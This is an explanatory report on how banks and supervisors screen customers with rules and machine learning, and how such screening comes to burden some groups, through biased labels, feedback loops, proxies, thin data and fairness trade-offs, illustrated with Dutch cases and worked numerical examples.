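# Bias when banks and financial regulators use AI to screen customers

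## How banks and regulators screen customers, and what counts as discrimination

Banks screen applicants and customers by checking their identity, comparing names with sanctions lists, monitoring payments for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing and fraud, and estimating whether borrowers will repay. Software handles the first stage of most of these checks. Some of it applies fixed rules written by staff, but a growing share uses machine learning, in which a program derives criteria from past cases. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, have begun to use similar tools to decide which institutions to examine.

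Screening is biased when it burdens one group of people more than another without sufficient reason. Members of that group answer more questions about their savings, wait longer for payments and get more refusals. But banks cannot treat everyone alike, because anti-money-laundering law requires them to distinguish risky customers from safe ones. Money laundering means making criminal income look legitimate. For example, a drug dealer buys a building with the proceeds and then sells it, so that the money seems to come from property. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), cites estimates that €15 billion to €20 billion is laundered in the Netherlands each year.

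### One customer's path through the checks

Awa, an invented customer, is a nurse with Senegalese nationality who lives and works in Rotterdam. She applies for a current account on her phone and photographs her passport, then her face. A machine-learning model scores how similar the two pictures are. If the score is high, she passes the check. If it is low, the bank may ask for another document, have an employee review her case or turn her away. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, lists remote account opening and digital identification among banks' uses of AI in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025).

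Next, the bank gives Awa a risk rating. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises banks' compliance with the country's anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft. DNB explains in *Countering discrimination by banks in Wwft-compliance* that the act requires banks to assess every customer's laundering risk and assign a risk profile. The bank considers Awa's job, her country of residence, the income she expects and the countries she expects to pay. It then puts her in a category such as low, medium or high, commonly using a points table that compliance staff have drawn up. Banks told DNB that they don't use nationality in this rating, but look at where customers live or pay tax and which countries their payments involve. If Awa's rating is higher, the bank asks about the origin of her money and monitors her more closely afterwards. If the risk is excessive and the bank cannot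 reduce it, the act requires the bank to refuse her or end the relationship.

The law requires extra checks on "politically exposed persons", meaning holders of high public office, and on their relatives. The Algemene Rekenkamer gathered answers from 75 former politicians and judges in this category. More than 90% said their bank had checked them, and 60% said it had also checked family members.

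Sanctions screening compares Awa's name with official lists of banned persons, and later does the same with the names of people she pays. Spellings vary between alphabets and between clerks, so the software also looks for near matches. It gives each possible match a similarity score, and an employee compares birth dates and addresses before clearing or confirming it. This can delay a payment. Supervisors care a good deal about matches that a bank misses. DNB (2026) describes feeding test data into the screening systems of banks and payment firms, and finding in 2022 that some did not work well enough.

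Transaction monitoring begins once the account is open and continues for as long as the person remains a customer. The system raises alerts, which mark customers or payments for further checking. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the older and newer ways of doing this at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. The aim is to catch money mules, account holders who receive stolen money and pass it on. OCBC's older system consisted of five reports with fixed thresholds on measures such as transaction speed or the number of counterparties. A typical rule of this sort flags anyone who makes more than a set number of transfers to new payees within a set number of days.

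The replacement is a machine-learning model made of many small decision trees. It takes 280 inputs, most of them counts and sums of payments over windows of 7 to 180 days, along with the customer's age, country of domicile and links to people the bank has reported before. It was trained on 2,176 customer records. The bank had labelled these using police seizure orders and its own investigators' verdicts, so the model learned partly from past human judgement. It estimates the probability that each customer is a money mule and raises an alert above 0.8. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can examine about 100. A language model then writes a short explanation for the analyst, who makes the decision.

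Analysts confirmed 61% of the old system's alerts and 89% of the new one's, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. On those figures, wrongly flagged customers fell from about 82 a month to about 33. The comparison covers one month at one bank, and the bank's own analysts reviewed the alerts.

If an alert isn't dismissed on first review, the bank usually sends the customer a letter with questions. The outcome then depends on how the customer copes with the letter. The Algemene Rekenkamer describes a fictional case based on its interviews. A mosque transfers money to its umbrella organisation for a collection, and the bank writes to ask where the money came from and how it will be used. The volunteer board sees the letter a week late, is frightened by its tone and misses the deadline. The bank blocks the account for a month, during which board members pay the staff's salaries themselves.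 If a customer's answers don't satisfy the bank, it can report the payments to the authorities and close the account. It is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report.

Banks also monitor the same payments to stop thieves, and this fraud detection has to work in seconds. If Awa's card suddenly buys electronics abroad at three in the morning, a model scores the purchase and the bank may hold it until she confirms. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them in 2025. In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks reported that fraud investigators follow up the alerts, although at some banks a person may get involved only afterwards, for instance when a customer complains. If a Dutch bank finds that a customer took part in fraud, for example by lending out her account, it can enter her in a register that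 other banks consult. That bars her from new financial products for up to eight years, though she can object to the entry.

Some years later Awa asks for a loan. Credit scoring uses her income, debts and repayment record to estimate the chance that she will default, and the estimate helps determine whether she gets the loan, how large it is and what interest rate she pays. Cometa's *FinTech and Traditional Banks* contrasts traditional lenders, which use scorecards and expert judgement, with online lenders, which add behavioural and platform data and use machine learning to decide within minutes. According to the ECB, banks often automate decisions on small retail loans, while staff decide on larger or more complicated loans with the model's help. At some banks the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask.

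### How much of this is machine learning

Headline figures on AI in banking are very high but not very informative. The EBA found that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and that the other 8% are testing or discussing it, but that count includes software that drafts meeting minutes.

The ECB's figures imply that about one in seven large banks had AI credit scoring in production and about one in three had AI fraud detection. Ten of the 13 banks in its workshops used AI for credit scoring, and those ten made up about 67% of all the large banks that reported such a system in live use, which implies a total of roughly 15. Ten also used AI for fraud detection, about 26% of the corresponding total, which implies roughly 38. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of large banks in the ECB's 2024 data at 110. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial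 Services Report* (2026) has higher figures, 58% of firms for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, but it covers financial firms worldwide and counts pilots. The EBA lists uses of AI in money-laundering checks but gives no percentage.

Singh and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression, the decades-old formula behind many scorecards, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The formula weighs a handful of inputs and converts the total into a probability. The models that the workshop banks did call AI were mostly decision trees, and the banks used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None of the 13 banks lets models keep learning after deployment, so a model's criteria stay the same until somebody retrains it. Banks also tend to run new credit models beside the old ones. A customer who is refused will often have been assessed by a rule, a learned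 model and an employee.

### Why banks prefer too many alerts to too few

Banks deal with two public bodies. The financial intelligence unit receives their reports of doubtful payments, analyses them and passes the serious ones to investigators. The supervisor examines whether banks are doing their checks properly, and can penalise those that are not or order them to fix the problems. In most EU countries banks report *suspicious* transactions, but Dutch banks have to report *unusual* ones. The Dutch legislature chose this lower bar so that banks would need to investigate less before reporting. New EU rules will end the difference in 2027.

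A bank can lose far more by failing to prevent money laundering than by checking a customer needlessly. ING in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021 paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle with Dutch prosecutors over serious failures to prevent laundering, and DNB put banks into long repair programmes with deadlines. A needless check mostly burdens the customer, who has to find the documents.

A bank can gain financially by checking customers who are very unlikely to be launderers. If a check costs the bank c, missing a launderer costs it F on average, and a customer launders money with probability p, then checking that customer pays whenever p × F is greater than c, or p is greater than c/F. With invented figures of €50 for c and €100,000 for F, the bank gains by checking anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above 1 in 2,000. At that threshold, 1,999 of every 2,000 customers checked would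 not be launderers, and the calculation leaves out their time and worry unless they leave, complain or sue.

Dutch figures fit this account. Banks' reports to the financial intelligence unit rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, when the eight banks whose supervision the Algemene Rekenkamer examined had about 13,000 full-time staff on anti-money-laundering work. Another of the Rekenkamer's fictional cases, modelled on real reports, concerns a man who deposits €19,000 in cash in ten transactions. He says the money was wedding gifts, and the bank accepts that such gifts are customary in his culture, but it reports him anyway because it cannot rule out laundering.

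The auditors acknowledge that the rise in reports could reflect sharper detection, but they concluded that DNB's repair programmes had in practice produced strict checks out of proportion to the risk. They based this on DNB's files, the intelligence unit's database and accounts from customers, and did no research inside the banks. DNB has said publicly since 2022 that checks should match the risk, but the auditors saw little of that change in its supervision up to 2024. The intelligence unit, which receives the reports, does not correct the excess either, because it does not assess the reports' quality or know which ones nobody has looked at.

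Learned models somewhat counteract this, since they rank cases and let a bank assign its limited analysts to the likeliest ones. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) cites HSBC's estimate that its tool finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the previous one, with 60% fewer alerts. Fewer alerts benefit customers on average, but the figure doesn't show which customers are flagged less often.

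### What the law forbids and what it demands

Equal-treatment law works from a list of protected characteristics, traits on which it forbids unjustified distinctions. The Dutch list in DNB's document includes race, nationality, religion, gender, disability and age. (OCBC's model leaves out gender and ethnicity but takes in age, which turned out to be its most influential input: older customers scored as riskier.)

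Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, arises when a rule that looks neutral burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. It does not require intent to harm. In 2006 the Dutch equal-treatment commission ruled that banks discriminated indirectly when they used postcodes to decide where to offer mortgages and on what terms. In 2014 its successor allowed an insurer to use postcodes to price life insurance, partly because the premiums differed so little.

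The Dutch anti-money-laundering act (Wwft) requires banks to sort customers by risk, monitor the riskier ones more closely and exclude those whose risk they cannot manage. The European legislation behind it also requires governments to respect fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination. Banks will therefore always treat some customers differently, and the legal question is on what grounds and by how much.

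DNB uses Senegal to illustrate the line between required checks and discrimination. Senegal was on the European Commission's list of high-risk countries when DNB wrote in 2024. A bank must run additional checks on a customer who transfers money there, whatever the customer's nationality. This includes someone who sends her mother in Dakar €100 a month. The bank may not run these checks on someone who lives and works in the Netherlands solely because she is a Senegalese national.

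But most people who send money to Senegal have family there, so the rule about the destination falls mainly on people of Senegalese origin, even though it never mentions them. The destination is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. DNB regards the additional check as lawful because the law requires it, but that justification is much harder to apply to a fourth round of questions about the same €100, a month-long block on the account, or a lower credit score. Anyone can read a fixed rule and see whether it mentions nationality, but detecting bias in a model that has learned to combine 280 inputs requires measuring who gets flagged.

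### Counting the mistakes

Measuring starts from four counts. Suppose that a monitoring system runs over 10,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launders money | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of people whom the system is meant to flag, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, 320 out of 9,900, or about 3.2%. In credit, it is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, 80 out of 400, or 20%. Banks like to quote precision because it shows how much of their analysts' time goes to real cases, but innocent customers have more reason to care about the false positive rate. OCBC's 61% and 89% are precision figures.

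The same system can have equal false positive rates but different precision in two populations. If it screens another 10,000 people, of whom only 10 launder money, and again catches 80% of launderers and wrongly flags 3.2% of innocent people, it raises 331 alerts, of which 8 are correct. Precision drops from 20% to about 2.4%. Innocent people in both populations face the same risk of a false alarm, but a flagged person in the second is far more likely to be innocent.

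Some of the four counts are missing for real customers. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. Even more information is missing for money laundering, because launderers who aren't caught look like innocent customers in the data. The Algemene Rekenkamer could not establish how many reports banks had filed for the three groups of customers it studied, or how many of those reports had led to proven laundering.

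## How a screening model comes to treat groups differently

A screening model can burden one group more than another even if nobody intends it and the model's data doesn't include group membership. This can happen in five ways. The model may be trained on records of who was suspected of a crime rather than who committed one. Its data may include outcomes only for people the bank checked or lent money to. Its inputs may act as proxies for a protected characteristic. It may have too little data on some groups. And the bank may apply a single threshold to groups with different base rates. Faulty records also distort tests for bias, because banks and their critics rely on the same records to run them.

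### Labels that record suspicion

A model learns from past cases. Each case consists of inputs, such as the cash a customer deposited in a month, and a label, the answer the model is meant to give. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are skewed, a model that matches them closely reproduces the skew.

A conviction would be the ideal label for training a money-laundering model, but there are far too few convictions, so banks use their own past decisions. According to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from the Dutch Banking Association, the banks' trade body, the labels in use include whether staff escalated a case internally, whether the bank reported the customer and whether it ended the relationship. The association writes that there is "no gold standard" among them, and that a more serious outcome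 isn't necessarily a more accurate label.

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes how such labels come about. The researchers trained experimental models on data from Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer that criminals can use for laundering, for example by insuring a stolen car and then claiming for damage to it. At Fremtind, a few experienced claims handlers largely decide which claims to escalate, alongside a system of fixed rules. The company settles 99.9% of claims without investigation, and the researchers counted uninvestigated claims as legitimate. Their data covered about 850,000 customers and included 148 claims labelled "laundering", which meant that Fremtind had refused the claim and reported the customer to the authorities. Public court records show no laundering prosecution in any of the 148 cases.

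The evidence varied a great deal between cases that have the same label in the training data. In one case, an electronic control unit in a damaged sports car carried the identity of a vehicle that had appeared on an international list of stolen cars. In another, a customer claimed $90,000 for a burglary that a locksmith judged to be staged, and said that many of the missing goods had been gifts. The investigator compared the value of the goods with the customer's tax and debt records, inferred an illegal source of income and reported the customer, without requesting the bank statements that might have settled the matter. The staged burglary was good evidence of fraud, but the inference about laundering was much weaker.

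Random labelling mistakes make a model less accurate, but mistakes that fall more heavily on one group also bias it against that group. Suppose that analysts review 1,000 alerts from each of two groups, and that 50 in each group concern real laundering. The analysts report those 50 and any others they can't explain. If people in the second group use more cash, or answer the bank's letters in a second language, the analysts might report 150 customers from the first group and 300 from the second. A model trained on these reports will rate the second group's habits as twice as suspicious. The Algemene Rekenkamer's man with the wedding money would be labelled a positive case in such a dataset.

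A bank won't find the problem by testing the model on other reports from the same analysts, since those have the same skew. Corrections from outside are rare too, because banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the field. Experience doesn't seem to make up for this either. Goldar and colleagues cite research that checked risk assessments against court outcomes and found experienced professionals no better than novices.

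Banks also judge new models against past reports of suspicious activity. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, complains that institutions design their monitoring so that no past report is "left behind", which produces too many alerts. The Dutch Banking Association accepts that a new model will miss some cases the old system reported, but still recommends measuring the share of those cases it catches. A model that stopped flagging wedding money would score worse on that measure.

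Suspicion can also spread from one customer to another. *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates faulty laundering data for researchers, includes errors in which accounts are flagged merely for dealing with a known launderer. One input to OCBC's money-mule model is a customer's links to people the bank has reported before. People send money mostly to relatives, friends and business contacts, who often share their background, so one mistaken report can raise the scores of others in the same community.

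### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The problem is worse in money-laundering records, because customers whom nobody checked are often labelled innocent in the training data, as they were in the Norwegian study.

Suppose a bank has two groups of 100,000 customers, each with 100 money launderers at any time. In the past the bank checked 20% of group A and 40% of group B, perhaps because of an old rule. Assume for simplicity that the bank picked people at random within each group, that checking a launderer always exposes them, and that new launderers replace those who are caught.

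| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual launderers | 100 | 100 |
| Customers checked | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Launderers found | 20 | 40 |
| Innocent customers checked | 19,980 | 39,960 |

The bank's records show 20 launderers in group A and 40 in group B. A model trained on these records, with everyone else counted as innocent, scores group B as twice as risky. The bank can make 60,000 checks a year and now divides them in proportion to the model's scores, so group A gets 20,000 and group B gets 40,000. These checks again find 20 launderers in group A and 40 in group B. The next year's records match the model's predictions exactly, as do those of every later year. An innocent customer in group B remains twice as likely to face a check as one in group A.

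The bank does even more harm if it uses all its checks on the higher-scoring group. It then finds 60 launderers in group B and none in group A, so group A's recorded risk falls to zero and its 100 launderers go undetected from then on. Every year, 59,940 innocent people in group B have to explain themselves.

The bank could correct the mistake using the figures in the table. For each group, it would divide the number of launderers it found by the number of checks, which gives 1 in 1,000 for both. This is harder in practice because real alerts don't pick customers at random. A high success rate may mean that laundering is common in a group, or that the alerts for that group are good at picking out launderers.

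Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how such a loop behaves in a simplified model of police patrols. One officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far. Each crime the officer discovers is added to the records, which makes another visit to the same area more likely. Ensign and colleagues represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day they draw a ball, send the officer to the area of that colour and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

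If crime is equally common in both areas, the division of visits settles at a random value rather than the even split one would hope for, and the odds depend only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With 20 red balls and 40 black ones, as in the bank's records, the red area ends up with a third of the visits on average and has about a 1 in 200 chance of ending up with at least half. Where crime rates do differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of visits going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100%.

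Information from outside the loop weakens it but doesn't remove it. Residents, for example, report crimes wherever the officer happens to be. The size of the effect can be calculated with a formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first has 48% of the crime. When residents' reports carry as much weight as the officer's discoveries, that area gets 46% of the visits in the long run. When they carry only a tenth of the weight, it gets 38%. Fraud models get more outside information than laundering models, because victims of fraud complain to their banks whether or not the bank suspected anything, while laundering seldom has a victim who notices.

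The proof by Ensign and colleagues covers a model that only counts past cases, and it doesn't measure how strong the feedback loop is at any bank. Real monitoring models weigh many inputs. At the banks in the ECB's workshops, the loop could only continue when staff retrained a model, which the Dutch Banking Association suggests doing about once a year. But Ensign and colleagues also assumed that the officer records crime truthfully in both areas. If analysts are quicker to report customers from one group, the groups' records diverge faster.

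Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues (2021) describe a similar loop in credit in *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators*. In their hypothetical example, a woman lives in a segregated neighbourhood where the only lender offers payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term. She repays on time, but the lender doesn't report this to the credit bureaus, so her score doesn't rise. Her low score attracts offers from other expensive lenders, and borrowing from them lowers it further. Two of the authors run a company that sells fair-lending software, but the example shows that ordinary reporting habits and a conventional credit score can create the loop without a learned model.

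### Proxies, and why deleting the protected characteristic does not help much

A proxy can enter a system through official guidance. International standards treat a new account held by a foreign resident as a warning sign. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, point out that international students and temporary residents often fit this description, and that they tend to make cross-border payments too. Whether fixed rules or a learned model combine these signs, the system will flag many students who have done nothing unusual for a student. (The same authors split such an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through the customer's behaviour.)

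Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs on age, domicile and the geography of payments in OCBC's money-mule model can introduce discrimination by proxy. Their answer is to monitor these inputs and review them periodically.

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) describes two ways that credit inputs can carry a group's disadvantage. First, an input may be accurate but reflect an injustice elsewhere. For example, if employers discriminate against women, lenders see lower incomes for them. Second, an input may be a poor measure of what the lender wants to know. The FICO score, the standard American credit score, counts mortgage payments but not rent. Minorities are more likely to rent, so they are more likely to get no benefit from years of paying for their housing on time.

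Gillis argues that deleting the protected characteristic from the data guarantees very little. She uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling a model's inputs will prevent discrimination in its outputs. Deletion does let a lender prove that a model never received an applicant's skin colour, whereas a loan officer can't unsee it.

Gillis tested how much deleting a personal characteristic from the data achieves, using a set of Boston mortgage applications with more than 40 items of information per applicant. She removed the applicants' age and trained a model to predict, from the remaining items, whether each person was older or younger than the local median. Then she did the same with marital status. The models scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.84 means that, given one older and one younger applicant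 picked at random, the model ranks them correctly 84% of the time. These were conventional mortgage data, and Gillis expects that a lender with information on shopping or phone use could predict such characteristics more accurately.

A credit model is trained to predict default from combinations of inputs. If age affects default, combinations that reveal age will improve the predictions, so the model will use them even if nobody intended it to infer age. Gillis distinguishes this from cases where the protected characteristic only stands in for something else. Race, for example, may predict default because it is correlated with wealth, which the lender can't see. Better data on wealth would then make race redundant. But if the characteristic itself affects default, as age may do through future earnings, better data only make it easier for the model to reconstruct the characteristic the lender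 deleted.

Removing race from a model's data can widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that would like to know applicants' ability, which affects their earnings, but sees only whether they went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so the lack of a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of each group have high ability, and that 4% of high-ability people default, compared with 12% of everyone else. All the high-ability people in the majority go to college, but only half of those in the minority get in. Minority applicants without a degree then default 8.6% of the time, because many of them are able people whom colleges rejected. If the minority makes up a tenth of the data, a model without access to race will assign a risk of 11.4% to everyone without a degree. Its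 average predicted risk is 9.2% for the minority and 7.0% for the majority, although both groups default at the same rate, 7.2%. A model that used race would get both averages right.

Gillis claims that nobody can tell in advance what deleting a characteristic such as race will do. She doesn't conclude that lenders should always include race. Including a characteristic that is itself related to default will probably widen the gap, and she doubts that US law would allow a lender to include it even to narrow one. Her simulations of default support her claim about deletion only loosely, because the Boston data contain no repayment records. She estimated which applications lenders had refused and scaled the results to published default rates, so her "defaults" partly reproduce lenders' past judgements. The test with age and marital status doesn't have this weakness.

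A stricter version of the remedy deletes the proxies as well, but it is hard to decide what counts as a proxy. One proposed US law would have barred credit scores from giving weight to any data highly correlated with race, sex or age, which would have ruled out a great deal of financial data. Another approach would exclude only inputs that are useful solely as substitutes for the protected characteristic. To apply it, a lender would need to know what causes default, and Gillis argues that nobody understands this well enough. Even postcodes, the classic proxy for race, probably carry information about default beyond their link to race.

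Other lawyers and economists think that controls on inputs can work. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each input, based on US employment case law. Akinwumi and colleagues take a middle position, in which regulators would require every lender, as a minimum, to remove protected characteristics and proxies, and tests of the model's results would follow. Both sides accept that removing only the protected characteristic isn't enough, but they disagree about whether there is a usable way to tell a proxy from a legitimate predictor.

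A model that isn't given race may also err in a group's favour. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform and found lower profits on loans to men and to Black borrowers. The researchers take this as a sign that these groups got relatively favourable terms.

### Too little data on some groups

When a group supplies few of the training cases, the model learns criteria that suit the majority. Gillis imagines a case where the number of children an applicant has predicts default among white applicants but not among others. A model that isn't given applicants' race has to give this input the same weight for everybody, and since most of the training cases are white applicants, the weight will suit them. Black applicants submitted less than 10% of the mortgage applications in US federal data for 2000.

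Laundering models learn from far fewer cases. If a minority accounted for 5% of the 148 laundering cases at Fremtind, the model would have about seven examples from that group, and two mistaken reports would be more than a quarter of them. Accuracy in that study improved as the model had more cases to learn from. A model trained only on laundering reports ranked 46% of the reported cases near the top of its list in the earliest test period and 66% in the latest. To make up for the shortage, Goldar and colleagues added 3,382 claims that staff had investigated for fraud, 1,800 of which had been closed for lack of evidence. This raised the average from 53% to 65%, but it also meant that the model learned from a much wider range of staff suspicions.

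A lender may also have little data on an individual applicant. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had a record too short or too old for a standard scoring model. If a lender knows little about an applicant, its best estimate of their risk is close to the average, which hurts good borrowers most. Longer records can also contain errors, and the US Federal Trade Commission found a confirmed error in at least one credit report for 21% of the people it sampled.

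Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 5%. Some of its applicants have long credit files and others have thin ones. In each group, half the applicants have a true risk of 2% and half have a true risk of 14%, so the average is 8%. The model can distinguish low-risk and high-risk applicants who have long files, so the lender accepts the low-risk half. It can't do this for applicants with thin files, so it gives them all a score of 8%, and the lender refuses them all. As a result, among people who would have repaid, the lender refuses 47% of those with long files and 100% of those with thin files.

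Transaction monitoring can also put new arrivals at a disadvantage. The Dutch Banking Association recommends including inputs that lower a customer's risk score, such as a stable payment history, but someone who arrived in the country three months ago can't have one.

### One threshold for groups with different base rates

Suppose now that a lender has correct labels and complete, plentiful data. A gap can still arise if default is more common in one group than in another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the reason in one formula:

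FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and FNR (the false negative rate, or miss rate) is the share of defaulters the system fails to flag. The share of all applicants who are correctly refused is p × (1 − FNR). For each correctly refused applicant, (1 − PPV)/PPV applicants are wrongly refused, which is one if precision is 50%. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of all applicants who are wrongly refused, and dividing that by the share who would have repaid, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

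Let precision be 50% and the miss rate 40% in two groups with base rates of 5% and 10%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would default, refused | 300 | 600 |
| Would repay | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Would repay, refused | 300 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 6.7% |

Refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate in both groups, and the lender catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a creditworthy member of group 2 is about twice as likely to be refused as a creditworthy member of group 1. The lender can't remove this difference without making one of the other two rates unequal.

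Chouldechova developed the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from the Florida county that ProPublica had studied and found that both claims were right. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates.

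The lender in the table has two ways of equalising the false positive rates. It can keep precision at 50% and refuse fewer people in group 2. To lower that group's false positive rate to 3.2%, it would have to miss 72% of the group's defaulters, compared with 40% in group 1. Or it can equalise both kinds of error and let precision differ, in which case about 68% of refusals would be correct in group 2 but only 50% in group 1. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be preferable in some cases. One way to achieve it is to set a different threshold for each group, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

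Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that range over many values. They considered three conditions. First, a score should match the actual default rate in each group, so that a tenth of the people who score 10% default, whichever group they belong to. Second, people who would default should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should hold for people who would repay. A score can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups default at the same rate. It can approximately satisfy them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores a loan officer assigns.

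### How far the impossibility result reaches

The result means that no single statistic can show whether a system is biased. When base rates differ, a well-built model can be equally precise for both groups and still flag innocent people in one group more often. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which condition to relax, and mathematics alone can't determine the choice. It depends on how much a mistake harms the customer, and wrongly blocking an account does more harm than asking an extra question.

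A lender can narrow the gap by improving its model's precision. If the lender in the table raised precision from 50% to 90% with the same miss rate, the false positive rates would fall to 0.35% and 0.74%. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4. Different base rates may also explain only part of a gap. With equal precision and equal miss rates, base rates of 5% and 10% produce a ratio of 2.1. If a lender with those base rates wrongly refuses people in group 2 six times as often as people in group 1, its precision or miss rate must also differ between the groups, and that difference needs another explanation.

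The most serious objection is that the base rates themselves may be biased. Chouldechova concedes that her data record who was caught again, not who reoffended. In the US statistics she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, the measured difference in reoffending is partly a difference in policing.

The bank with two groups of 100,000 customers shows how this can mislead. Innocent people had a 20% chance of a check in group A and a 40% chance in group B. In the true figures, the base rate and precision are both 0.1% in each group. The whole gap comes from the miss rate, which is 80% in group A and 60% in group B because the bank looks harder in group B. In the bank's own records, the base rates appear to be 0.02% and 0.04% and the bank seems to have missed nobody, so the whole gap appears to come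 from the base rates. Both sets of figures satisfy Chouldechova's formula. The bank could therefore cite the impossibility result to defend a gap that its own past checks created, even though the true base rates are equal and the result doesn't apply.

To find out which account is true, a bank has to investigate customers its model did not flag. The Dutch Banking Association recommends this practice, which it calls "below-the-line sampling", but warns that samples tend to be small because analysts have little time, and that staff often use a quicker procedure to review them, without contacting the customer. Small samples are of little use when laundering is rare. If 1 customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a random sample of 1,000 customers has a 37% chance of containing none. Lenders have better evidence because they eventually learn which of the people they accepted repaid.

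## Controlled tests of money-laundering models, name matching and face checks

A bank seldom finds out which of its unflagged customers launder money, so researchers build tests where they know the right answers. They simulate payments and decide in advance which ones are laundering, screen invented customers under names they have chosen, or ask volunteers whose identity they know to photograph themselves. They can then count every mistake and see whom it affects.

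### Simulated payments with a country attached

Multerer and colleagues, who pointed out the risk to international students, ran what they believe is the first test to split a laundering model's dependence on customers' countries into a direct and an indirect part. Five of the six work at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, and the sixth works at the bank UBS. They used a public IBM dataset of simulated payments rather than customer data. It contains 5.08 million payments over 18 days between about 515,000 accounts at about 30,000 banks, and labels 5,177 of the payments, about 0.1%, as laundering.

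The dataset has no customer profiles, so the researchers gave each account a country and an activity score. They took the country from the name of the account's bank or, if that didn't identify it, inferred it from the currency the bank paid out most often. The activity score is log(number of payments + 1) + log(total value in thousands of dollars + 1). They treated the sender's country as the protected characteristic and activity as a mediator, a variable that carries part of the country's influence to the model. They reasoned that people in different countries pay differently, and that a bank may react to how a customer pays but not to where the customer is from.

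The experiment used three models, each trained once on the original data and once with country and activity added. XGBoost consists of many small decision trees, like OCBC's money-mule model, and assesses each payment separately. The other two, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, are graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so they can also learn from an account's neighbours. GNN-PNA is the more powerful of the two.

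The F1 score measures a model's accuracy by combining precision with recall, the share of laundering payments that the model catches: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect model scores 1. With the added data, GNN-GIN had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.45, so its F1 score was 0.42.

To see how much a model depends on country, the researchers changed the sender's country and ran the model again. Write Ŷ for the model's output, which is 1 if it flags a payment and 0 if it doesn't, and Ŷ(US) for the output after they set every sender's country to the United States, the largest group. The flip rate is the share of payments for which the output changes:

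flip rate = P(Ŷ ≠ Ŷ(US))

The flip rate doesn't show whether the change helps or hurts anyone. The total effect does. It compares the share of payments flagged (written E, for average) when every sender is in some country *a* with the share flagged when every sender is in the United States:

total effect = E[Ŷ(*a*)] − E[Ŷ(US)]

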